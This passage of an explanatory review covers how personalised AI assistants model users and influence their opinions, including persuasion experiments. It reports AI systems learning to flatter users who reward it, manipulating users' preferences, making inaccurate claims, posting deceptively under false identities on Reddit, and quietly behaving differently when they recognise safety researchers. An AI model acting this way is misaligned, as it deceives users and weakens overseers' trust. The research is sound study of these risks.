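# How personalised AI assistants influence human opinions, decisions and autonomy

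## What is a personalised AI assistant, and how does it model its user?

A personalised AI assistant is a conversational AI system, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, that adapts its replies or actions to information about the individual user. The information may be a salary the user typed in months ago, a bank balance, or a guess at the user's age based on their writing. The system's *user model* is whatever it holds or infers about a person and uses to shape its output. Some user models are written notes the person can open and correct. Others exist only as patterns in the software's internal calculations, which no settings page displays.

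Recommender systems and targeted advertising have adapted to individuals for decades. Assistants differ because people talk with them, often at length and about private matters. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) attribute the particular risks of persuasion by generative AI to this back-and-forth and how long it can last. More than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about budgeting, investments and financial plans, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026).

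### What the model receives

A personalised AI assistant is built on a large language model, a program that continues text one fragment at a time. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, the model acquires most of its core capabilities when developers first train it on an enormous body of writing. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on curated data, to bring its behaviour into line with their own values and users' expectations.

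After that, the model normally stays fixed while people use it, and it retains nothing about them. *Language Models Model Us*, an early experiment on what GPT-3.5 could infer about essay writers, compares the start of each conversation to a blank slate that fills up as the user types. The model can usually take account of a particular person only if the text it receives contains something about them. This text consists mainly of the *system prompt*, which holds background instructions that the user does not normally see, and the conversation so far.

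Suppose a woman in Denver who earns $62,000 a year asks how to save more money over the next three months. Here are three versions of what the model might receive, each much shorter than a real system prompt.

| What the system knows | Text the model receives |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | "You are a helpful assistant." Then the question: "How can I save a bit more over the next three months?" |
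| Salary and city, which the user stated | "You are a helpful assistant. The user earns $62,000 a year and lives in Denver." Then the same question. |
| An anxious temperament, which software inferred | "You are a helpful assistant. From past conversations: the user worries about money and often wants reassurance." Then the same question. |

If the model has only the question, it has to write an answer that would suit anyone. The salary and city let it estimate take-home pay, set a monthly target and allow for local rents. The note about worry could change only the tone, so that the same plan opens more gently, or it could change the plan's emphasis, for instance by putting an emergency fund first. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) calls the first *style-based personalisation*, which fits the manner of speaking to the user, and the second *context-based personalisation*,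 which fits the framing and emphasis of the argument to the user's circumstances and values.

OpenAI's announcement shows ChatGPT answering a request for a savings plan with and without the user's account data. Without it, ChatGPT gave generic advice: cut takeaways from five a week to two, wait 48 hours before larger purchases, and automate transfers. With accounts connected, it cited a $110,000 salary and about $1,620 spent on dining and drinks between 1 February and 9 May. It proposed limiting dining to $450 a month, set limits for other categories, and estimated the total saving at about $705 a month.

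Both versions give much the same advice, but the personalised one overstates the savings. Spending $1,620 over those 98 days comes to roughly $500 a month, so a $450 cap saves about $50, not the $150 to $250 stated in the reply. Together, all its caps and targets would cut the spending it lists by roughly $240 to $350 a month, at most half the advertised total. A reader who recognises their own salary and restaurant bills could easily mistake the reply for a careful audit.

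### How information about the user gets in

The most direct way for an assistant to get information about its users is for them to write it themselves. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) gives ChatGPT's "custom instructions" and Gemini's "personal context" as examples of interfaces built for this. The Denver user could enter her salary there once and never mention it again. Users can also adjust the assistant's style separately. Rahman and colleagues note that ChatGPT asks people whether they like its current personality and adjusts to the answer.

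An assistant with memory stores information from past conversations and supplies it to the model in later ones, often as a summary. Companies disclose little about how they do this, but Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a version they built for an experiment. In it, 992 people talked to an assistant about relationships over five days. For one group, the researchers generated a summary of all the sessions so far at the end of each day and added it to the next day's system prompt. For another, they used Gemini 3.1 Pro to turn each person's intake questionnaire into a written description. A score of 4 out of 5 on one scale became "often stays on task", and a high "need for cognition" became "likes mental challenges".

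Summaries like these lose information, and writing them takes judgment. If the Denver user wrote one night that an unpaid bill was keeping her awake, a summary might record an episode ("had a billing problem in March") or a trait ("anxious about money"). The model that later answers the savings question receives only the summary, so it cannot check whether she ever had that trait.

Connected accounts can give an assistant information that the user never typed. For example, ChatGPT's finance feature connects to accounts at more than 12,000 financial institutions. OpenAI opened it to US subscribers on the Pro plan in May 2026 and to those on the cheaper Plus plan on 25 June. ChatGPT can read balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it cannot see full account numbers or make changes to the accounts. A separate store of "financial memories" holds what users say about their goals and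 obligations, such as a loan from their parents. Users can view and delete these memories, and temporary chats have no access to the accounts. If a user disconnects an account, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but figures already mentioned in conversations stay in the chat history until the user deletes those conversations. OpenAI also wants users to be able to act on recommendations through partners such as the software company Intuit, for example by applying for a recommended credit card without leaving ChatGPT.

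Assistants that carry out tasks on a person's computer pick up information about the user more haphazardly. According to *User awareness in frontier models*, Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, includes the user's account email address in the text the model receives. OpenClaw, another agent, asks for a name during set-up. A model may also find out who its user is from personal files. In the paper's experiments, models predicted their own behaviour differently when they could recognise a particular person, and the change was largest for well-known AI safety researchers. The models rarely mentioned this in their written reasoning.

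A fourth route is the conversation itself. The Denver user may open with "sorry, this is probably a stupid question, I keep lying awake over it". The assistant can respond to those words even though no software has labelled her anxious.

Personalisation through training leaves no such trace in the text. Developers collect people's ratings of replies and train the model further on them, or they train a *reward model*, a second program that predicts how highly a given user would rate a reply and so helps to select or shape what the assistant produces. If the Denver user has always given soothing answers the higher marks, she may get a soothing answer about her savings although neither the system prompt nor her question contains anything about her temperament. People seem to like the results. Akbulut and colleagues cite work by Kirk and colleagues (2026) in which users preferred replies from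 models fine-tuned on preference data both to unpersonalised replies and to replies from models that had user information in the prompt. (Training on approval can also encourage *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.)

### How well models infer what users leave unsaid

The best evidence on basic demographic facts comes from real chat histories. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) uses the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, together with each person's age bracket, gender and country. Of the messages, 34.5% contained personal information. The researchers removed messages in which people explicitly described themselves, then asked the openly available model Llama-3.3-70B to infer the writers' demographics from the rest.

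The answers were scored with F1, which combines how often the model is right when it names a category with the share of that category's members it finds. A perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. For country and gender, the first 5% of a history was nearly enough to reach these scores.

These averages give more weight to larger groups and hide some very lopsided errors. The model classed half of the women as men. It assigned the wrong country to about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis, often labelling them American or British, and it never correctly identified anyone as 45 or over. Zaman and Garimella reviewed 600 of the model's explanations and found that it stereotyped technical topics as male, technical skill as Western, fluent English as American and up-to-date interests as young. An assistant that relied on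 guesses like these might well give a fifty-year-old woman who writes software in Lahore savings advice suited to a young man in Ohio.

The scores may also slightly overstate the model's ability. The same Llama model did the filtering and the guessing, so any self-description it failed to filter out could help it guess. The filter also looked for statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, which left many clues to a user's country, including strong ones such as a Brazilian writing in Portuguese.

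Temperament is harder to infer. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, trained small language models to sort 668 ChatGPT users into three levels of each personality trait, using 62,090 of their chats. The models beat chance in several cases, but not all. One of the stronger results was for extraversion in chats about relationships and personal reflection, where accuracy was 44% above the baseline. If the baseline was a one-in-three guess, the predictions were still wrong slightly more often than right. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, compared the inferences of three general-purpose models with the questionnaire answers of 555 people who had talked in interviews about recent emotional experiences. They stressed the models' limitations and urged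 caution in clinical use. Newer models may do better, but on this evidence the "anxious" line in the Denver user's prompt is far less reliable than the line with her salary.

Models have scored much higher on easier tests. In *IP-Dialog* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed human annotators at inferring a user's attributes from dialogue when choosing from a fixed list. On questions that required using such attributes, GPT-4o scored 81.8%, Claude 76.4% and the humans 68.8%. However, the dialogues were synthetic and contained planted cues, which real users may not provide.

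Users can ask an assistant what it has inferred about them. The Star's *4 prompts that can tell you what chatbots really know about you* (2026) gives prompts for doing this with ChatGPT and Gemini, but the answers need careful interpretation. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) tried something similar with 15 Japanese users and found that the systems always produced an answer when asked to infer psychological traits, even when they had no explicit facts to report. Participants tended to find some of these inferences accurate. This is only suggestive because the sample was so small, and because people readily recognise themselves in general descriptions of character.

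In all these tests, models worked from existing text. An assistant can also ask questions, which seems to make a real difference to what it can learn. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had 16,000 people play guessing games in which they had an incentive to keep a secret if their conversation partner was an AI. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk to alignment researchers, the institute's Gausen reported that the AI systems were better than humans at getting the secret out of them. Gausen gave no success rate, so it is unclear how much better. Still, the players were trying to hold something back, and most people who ask for help with their savings are not.

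### Reading the user model from inside

An assistant can infer things about its user that affect its replies, even if it never states them. To detect these inferences, researchers examine the model's internal states, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. They train a *probe*, a small classifier that estimates one attribute, such as the user's gender, from those numbers alone. Chen and colleagues (2024) built probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They also showed that changing the model's internal representation of the user changes its replies.

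*What gives you away* uses these probes to test which details of a message change a model's estimate of its user. It alters one feature at a time in 48 neutral messages to make 520 pairs, and measures how much each change shifts the probes' readings in a small Llama model. Adding one emoji flipped the gender reading in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. More complex grammar raised the education estimate, while typos and missing punctuation tended to lower it. Words such as "five-star" changed the reading of socioeconomic status in 6 of 10 cases, while words such as "cheapest" changed it in 1 of 16. British spelling made almost no difference. Results were similar in three other small models.

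The results were badly skewed towards male from the start, with a message containing no clue to gender read as male with a probability of 0.94. "As a mum of three" lowered this only to about 0.5. "My husband and I" read as slightly more male than the neutral message, which several commenters took as a sign that something was wrong with the method. The author suspected that such a small difference between single phrases would not replicate. Probes also capture only part of what a model represents, and large commercial models may behave differently. The mood probe only partly separates the user's own emotion from the emotional tone of the conversation. This matters for the Denver user because the probe can confuse a message about a frightening bill with a message from a frightened person.

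Errors of this kind can affect the reply. In one demonstration, a user asked how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight. Adding an emoji to the end of the message switched the model's reading of the user's gender from male to female, and the answer focused more on anxiety and reassurance. Pushing the internal representation back towards male, with the emoji still in place, removed the talk of anxiety. This is a single example, but it resembles the anxious-temperament case in the savings example, with no stored note and no statement from the user about their feelings.

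### Influence, persuasion, manipulation, autonomy

A reply can fit its user closely without changing their mind. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) treats what AI can get people to do as a separate question. Gausen defines influence broadly, as an AI system convincing someone to do, believe or feel something that they otherwise would not have.

*Persuasion* is influence that changes a belief or choice by offering reasons that the person can inspect and reject. Experimenters often use the word more loosely. Gausen, for example, applies it to any direct convincing. A "persuasive" model in an experiment may therefore be one that shifted people's views, whether or not its reasons were good. *Manipulation* is influence that works by deceiving a person or bypassing their judgment, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. *Autonomy* means governing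 one's life by one's own beliefs, values and choices, and theories differ on what makes these a person's own.

Suppose the assistant tells the Denver user that her rent takes 40% of her pay, and that moving to a cheaper flat would save her more than cancelling any subscription. If the figure is right, this is persuasion, because she can check the sum and still decide she likes the flat enough to stay. The assistant manipulates her if it instead plays on her fear of debt to hurry her into a savings product before she has compared it with others, even if every sentence in its reply is true.

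## Does knowing more about a user make an assistant more persuasive?

An assistant that knows the Denver user's rent can build its case for a cheaper flat around that figure. To test whether this makes the case more persuasive, researchers have to compare it with an equally good argument that leaves her circumstances out. Some of the best-known results on personalised persuasion come from other comparisons, such as between a personalised AI and a human. Experiments that have compared the two kinds of argument have had mixed results. In political experiments, arguments that used personal information were little more persuasive than good general ones. In a 2026 experiment on investment choices, personal information made a large difference on some measures and none on others.

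### Political arguments with and without a profile

Tailored persuasion is older than language models. Rahman and colleagues cite work in which advertisements matched to people's inferred personalities drew more clicks and purchases. They also cite a review of 57 studies of printed health materials, which found that personalised versions were better at changing readers' behaviour. Matz and colleagues (2024) then had a language model write the messages, so that tailoring them took little effort. Those fitted to a reader's profile were more persuasive than unpersonalised ones.

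Personalisation has worked less well in politics. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 up to nine facts about each recipient, but its tailored messages were no more effective on average than a well-written generic one. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reports that Argyle and colleagues found that AI-written content changed attitudes but that personalising it brought only modest gains.

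A live conversation might give a model more opportunity to use personal information. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and GPT-4 was instructed to use these details to argue more persuasively. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

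In the best-known result, GPT-4 with a profile of the person it was debating was more persuasive than a human opponent without one. Debating GPT-4 instead of a human raised the odds that people would agree more with their opponent by 81.2%. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.) When GPT-4 and the human opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time.

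This comparison changes both the opponent, from human to GPT-4, and whether the opponent had a profile. GPT-4 without a profile had odds 21.9% higher than the humans', a difference that could easily be chance. Comparing GPT-4 with and without a profile isolates the effect of personalisation. The odds were 48.7% higher with the profile, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher, so the profile may have had no effect or may have more than doubled the odds.

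The original article called this last difference statistically significant. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (September 2026) fixed a calculation error, which raised the P value from 0.04 to 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They now advise caution about attributing the result to personalisation. Descriptions written before the correction often overstate the finding. *LLM-Generated Ads*, for example, treats the debates as evidence of the "potency of personalization in dialogue". Human debaters gained no detectable advantage from seeing the profile.

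A much larger experiment points to a real but small benefit from personalisation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

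Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising the models. The simplest added the participant's initial rating, and their reasons for it, to the prompt. Another trained models on conversations labelled with this information and nine demographic and political facts. The most elaborate used a reward model, given the same information, to select the candidate reply most likely to persuade that participant. Across all three, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. No method added more than one point in any experiment.

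Other changes to the models did far more:

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Personalising the model to the participant | 0.43 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model trained for persuasion (open-source models) | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, not the August 2024 one | 3.50 |

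The more persuasive models also tended to make more factual claims. On average, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion, so the gain from a personal profile was about the same as the gain associated with one or two extra claims.

The extra facts were not always true. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model making so many claims may run out of reliable ones. Inventing facts did not seem to be what persuaded people, since a model became no more persuasive when Hackenburg and colleagues explicitly told it to fabricate information.

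A pooled estimate across many experiments would help, but there are few to pool. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly implemented personalisation. No meta-analysis of the question seems to have appeared since.

### A choice between three stocks

Rahman and colleagues studied a choice that depends on a person's own priorities. They asked 240 US adults with stock market experience to rank three anonymised drug companies as long-term investments. For each company, participants saw real market data and arguments for and against buying its shares. The evidence supported more than one ranking, and participants' first rankings covered all six possible orders.

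Each participant then discussed the companies with GPT-5.4, which argued for a ranking that the researchers had fixed in advance, whatever the participant's own. The AI always drew on the same evidence and followed the same six steps. It would open with its full ranking, for instance, and later concede a strength of its second choice before defending its first. Only the personalisation varied:

- For style, the AI fitted its reply length, punctuation, tone and hedging to the participant's results on a personality test. A very extraverted person might get exclamation marks and emojis.
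- For context, it tied every reply to at least one fact about the participant's life, such as their job, income band or household. It also presented their values as priorities, as in "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip".

Sixty people received neither kind of personalisation, sixty received both, sixty received only style and sixty only context.

Context-based personalisation made people much more likely to change their ranking. Of the 120 people who received it, 71 did so (59.2%), compared with 42 of the 120 who did not receive it (35.0%). Rahman and colleagues express this as an *odds ratio*, the odds in one group divided by the odds in the other, where 1 means no difference. The conversion goes like this:

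- With context, 71 people changed their ranking and 49 did not, so the odds were 71 ÷ 49 = 1.45.
- Without context, 42 changed it and 78 did not, so the odds were 42 ÷ 78 = 0.54.
- The odds ratio is 1.45 ÷ 0.54 = 2.69.

The published figure is 2.76 because the statistical model also accounts for style. People were 1.7 times as likely to reconsider (59.2% against 35.0%), though the published figure is easy to misread as meaning nearly three times as likely.

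The paper's other main figure, an odds ratio of 2.04, concerns how far people moved towards the AI's ranking. Distance from that ranking is the total number of places by which the stocks differ from their positions in it, and movement is the reduction in that distance. Someone who ranks the stocks B, A, C when the AI argues for A, B, C starts at a distance of 2. If they then swap A and B, the distance falls to 0, a movement of 2. Average movement was 0.98 without context-based personalisation and 1.48 with it.

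An odds ratio of 2.04 means that context roughly doubled the odds of moving by at least any given amount. For example, if 40% of people would have moved closer without context, the odds are 0.67. Multiplying by 2.04 gives odds of 1.36, or about 58% of people. The two outcomes can differ because a person may reorder the stocks without ending up closer to the AI's ranking.

Matching the user's style had no reliable effect. Slightly more people changed their ranking when the AI matched their style (53.3% against 40.8%), but this difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested, and style matching did not affect movement towards the AI's ranking. Similarly, research on charitable giving reviewed in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) found that changing an agent's emotional language or personality altered trust and empathy but did not consistently alter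 donations. However, Rahman and colleagues tested style less strongly than context. Participants who received style matching rated the AI's manner as slightly more tailored to them (5.23 out of 7, against 4.72), whereas context raised the corresponding rating from 3.39 to 5.57. Neither kind of personalisation led people to rate the AI as more correct, trustworthy, intelligent or likeable.

Participants in the same study also used sliders from 0 to 100 to say how likely they were to invest in each company. If context made the AI's case more convincing, it should have moved these ratings further too, but the gap between the AI's first and last choices shifted in the AI's favour by almost the same amount with context (27.6 points) as without (27.4). Perhaps context mostly affected people who already saw two stocks as nearly equal, so that a small change of mind was enough to reverse their order.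 The study is also too small to rule out an effect on the ratings, as a difference of almost ten points in either direction would fit the data, and nobody had money at stake.

### Why the results differ

The political experiments may have used the wrong kind of information. Age and party give only a rough idea of why someone holds a view, but an AI that knows the person's own reasons can respond to them directly. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 talk with people who believed in conspiracy theories, addressing each participant's own belief and the evidence they offered for it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* reports that belief fell by about 21% and that the effect was still present two months later. However, Costello and colleagues did not run matching dialogues in which GPT-4 ignored those reasons, so we can't tell how much the tailoring contributed.

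The *Science* experiments come closer to testing this. Their simplest method of personalisation gave the model the participant's own explanation of their view, which added less than a point. Appeals to values did no better. Models told to reframe an issue in moral terms were less persuasive than models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. So knowing a user's reasons probably doesn't, by itself, explain why the investment study's results differ from those of the political studies.

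The type of decision is a more promising explanation. Household income has little to do with whether most policies are right, so mentioning it may not make a political argument more persuasive. But income can matter a lot in a *preference-sensitive decision*, where the choice between several defensible answers depends on what the person values. For example, the Denver user has good reason to avoid a volatile investment if she may need her savings within a year. The older findings on health materials fit this pattern, because health behaviour is also a personal matter.

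But the personal details in the stock experiment could not have worked by supplying good reasons of this sort, because the researchers fixed the AI's ranking without regard to the participant. The AI could have told two teachers of the same age and income that their circumstances favoured opposite rankings. At most, the details made each argument *feel* relevant. None of these studies applied the same personalisation to both a political question and a personal choice, so they cannot show whether the type of decision matters.

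In the conversation experiments, even the "unpersonalised" AI could read what people wrote and respond to it, so these experiments measure what a profile adds to an assistant that is already answering a particular person. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and the figure for GPT-4.5 was 52%. Some of that advantage may come from answering people's actual objections, which is personalisation in the everyday sense. It may also come from spending longer on the topic and hearing more facts. A small effect of profiles therefore does not show that fitting an argument to its listener is unimportant.

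If anything, this makes the investment result harder to explain. The baseline AI in that study already had the participant's initial ranking and the reasons for it. Context-based personalisation then increased reconsideration further by adding facts irrelevant to which stock was better.

Limits on what the AI could say may help explain this pattern. Rahman and colleagues restricted the AI to the evidence on the company cards, and Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of a debate. In the *Science* experiments, models could use as many facts as they liked. When an AI cannot add facts, framing is one of the few ways left to strengthen its case. If this is right, personalisation should matter less in everyday use, where assistants write at length and can search the web. Neither team set out to test this explanation, so it is only a guess.

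The studies may disagree partly because they measured influence differently. Personalisation made little or no difference on the sliders in the investment study or on the similar 0-to-100 scales in the *Science* experiments, but participants' rankings in the investment study did shift. That study also had only 240 participants, so the odds ratio for movement towards the AI could plausibly be anywhere from 1.23 to 3.38, and small studies that detect an effect tend to overestimate it.

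*Persuasion with Large Language Models* argues that researchers should ask which kind of personalisation works best, and by how much, because a personalised system can do everything a generic one can and more. That reasoning holds for an ideal persuader, which could ignore a profile when it didn't help, but real ones may use a profile badly, as the human debaters perhaps did. For now, a profile can reasonably be expected to make arguments about public questions a little more persuasive. It may help considerably more when someone is choosing between close options, but the evidence for this is a single experiment with hypothetical investments.

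### Persuasion without a profile

An assistant may be very persuasive even if it gains little from a user's profile. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people in 18,978 text conversations. Participants did not know whether they were talking to an AI or a person. The study did not compare personalised AI with generic AI.

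On UK policy questions, the AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points out of 100 more than a chat about a neutral topic did. Every group of humans did worse:

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

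The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation each and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them used a coaching tool for eight hours, which showed them how their conversations had gone and what the AI would have said in their place. The AI's lead, estimated separately for each experiment, fell from 6.0 to 4.1 points.

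The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under these limits, its factual claims dropped from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants were also poor at noticing which claims were false.

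In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied less on facts than on telling stories, appealing to what the other person valued, or asking questions and listening. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the others. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that making many claims may work because it makes it more likely that one of them is the argument the listener is most receptive to. If so, an assistant could partly make up for lacking a profile of the user by giving more arguments. For example, it could give the Denver user all 37 reasons for moving flat without knowing which would sway her.

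The AI also raised more money than human canvassers. In the last experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence.

These effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

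### Outside the laboratory

Researchers agree that AI is persuasive in these experiments, but disagree about how much this tells us about ordinary life. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention, which participants in experiments are paid to give. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, once the cost of reaching people is included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is much smaller than one might expect from a machine that can talk to millions of people at once.

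Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, goes further and places current AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional across a much wider set of skills, including deception, building relationships and shaping mass opinion. Linch accepts that AI beat the experts at the tasks they were set, but regards those tasks as contrived and doubts that we can learn much about larger gifts from donations of fractions of a pound. Linch's estimate is lower mainly because AI persuasion seems to have had little visible effect on the world so far.

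That is weak evidence about ability, because if few people have used AI for sustained persuasion, its effects would be hard to see however skilled it was. Linch also describes a case in which AI did better in a real setting than in a test. OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and the model ranked at about the 78th percentile of human users. When researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum itself, the accounts reached the 98th percentile. But the accounts used false identities, including that of a rape victim, and the forum attracts people who want to hear the other side.

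Hackenburg and colleagues share some of the doubts. Their policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, which they think would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. They also think the number of people a message reaches may matter more than its quality. Their persuaders were strangers to the participants, and a friend, a doctor or someone talking face to face might be more persuasive.

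The attention problem seems serious for a political campaign and much less so for a personalised assistant. The Denver user started the conversation about her savings herself. But an assistant answering her question is not normally instructed to persuade her of a conclusion that someone else has chosen, as the AI was in nearly every experiment described here. The laboratory results are most relevant when a user starts the conversation and the assistant has been instructed to persuade them, for example if a company's assistant favours the company's own products when a customer asks for advice.

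The largest gap in the evidence concerns repeated use. A person may consult the same assistant every week for years, while most of these experiments measured a single conversation or a handful of them. The five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues is an exception. An effect that shrinks by about six-sevenths within months has limited importance if it happens once. It is still unknown whether regular conversations would keep renewing the effect or people would learn to discount what they hear.

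## What happens when an assistant learns to please its user?

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI what to argue for. An assistant can also learn to influence its users without being told to, because developers train it partly on whether people like its replies. People often like to hear that they are right, so this training can produce sycophancy. If the assistant can tell its users apart, it may learn to flatter only those who reward it.

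### How approval can teach selective flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how users' approval enters training. Once a model has learned from examples of good replies, OpenAI gives it prompts, scores its replies, and adjusts it to make high-scoring replies more likely. The scores combine several *reward signals*, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Any habit that raises the score becomes more common, even if the developer never intended it and the model has no desire for approval.

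Suppose a developer scores a budgeting assistant only by how often users press the thumbs-up button. When a user proposes an unwise purchase, the assistant can be candid or flattering. Nine users in ten give a thumbs-up to 70% of candid replies and 65% of flattering ones. The tenth gives a thumbs-up to 60% of candid replies and 95% of flattering ones.

| What the assistant does | Approval from nine users in ten | Approval from the tenth | Average |
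|---|---|---|---|
| Is candid with everyone | 70% | 60% | 69% |
| Flatters everyone | 65% | 95% | 68% |
| Flatters only the tenth user | 70% | 95% | 72.5% |

If the system cannot tell users apart, it gets slightly more approval by being candid with everyone than by flattering everyone. Once it can recognise the tenth user, it does better by flattering only that user. If it classifies each kind of user correctly with probability p, its average approval is 64.5 + 8p percent. This is higher than the approval it gets by being candid with everyone once p exceeds about 56%, which is only slightly better than a coin toss.

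These figures are invented, but a model can learn to flatter selectively as long as some users rate flattery above candour and it has some clue to who they are. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that a model generally has no information about the paid raters on whom developers have usually relied, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. A user's thumbs-up, however, comes with a conversation, and perhaps a stored memory, that contains a lot of information about that user.

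### Which version of the user counts?

The budgeting example treats each person's tastes as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers what happens when the assistant can change them. In one example, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food. It is unclear whether the assistant should follow her earlier instruction or her later one.

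Suppose that the developers of Alice's assistant trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. It may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than continually encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly, feeling content and approving of what the assistant did, although she might have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

Standard training methods use a single reward function, R, to score each step of an interaction and try to find the behaviour with the highest total score. Carroll and colleagues replace R with a family of functions, R_θ, where θ represents the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how the user judges what happens. Each of the assistant's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. The user may therefore score the same event differently next year than today, so the total to maximise is undefined until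 someone decides which scores to add up.

In the simplest case, an assistant can either leave a man called Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. Bob would score the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at +100. If Bob scores every step as he feels at the time, the running total goes from −100 to 0 to +100, so from the third step on, converting him scores higher than leaving him alone. Yet the original Bob would want the assistant never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them, while the converted Bob would want it to show him them every time.

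It's tempting to say that the original Bob is obviously right. But imagine piano lessons in place of the conspiracy theories, and a child who hates the first lesson and loves the later ones. The numbers could be identical, and many people would approve of the influence. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone may not determine whose judgment should count. They compare eight ways of choosing and find a fault in each:

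| Whose scores count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | The system gains by turning users into people who are easier to satisfy |
| The user at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The user at the start | People can get stuck with views they might have outgrown |
| The user as they would have become without the system | The system cannot aim to help people improve beyond that |
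| The user at each moment, with a ban on changing them | The system may be able to do very little |
| The user now, ignoring all later effects | Some harmful influence pays off immediately, as with clickbait |
| One version that somebody has judged to be the right one | Somebody has to make that judgment |
| Every possible version, each of which must find the system at least as good as no system | If the versions disagree, the system may have to do nothing |

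A system that sticks to the user's original wishes can end up pressuring them, even though this may sound like the safest choice. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that served this ambition would push him into poetry and keep him writing after he had come to hate it.

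They liken the usual method of training on human ratings to letting the user decide at the end of an interaction, because people rate a reply after it has had a chance to flatter or mislead them. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without having solved this problem, and AI assistants might too.

### From simulated users to ChatGPT

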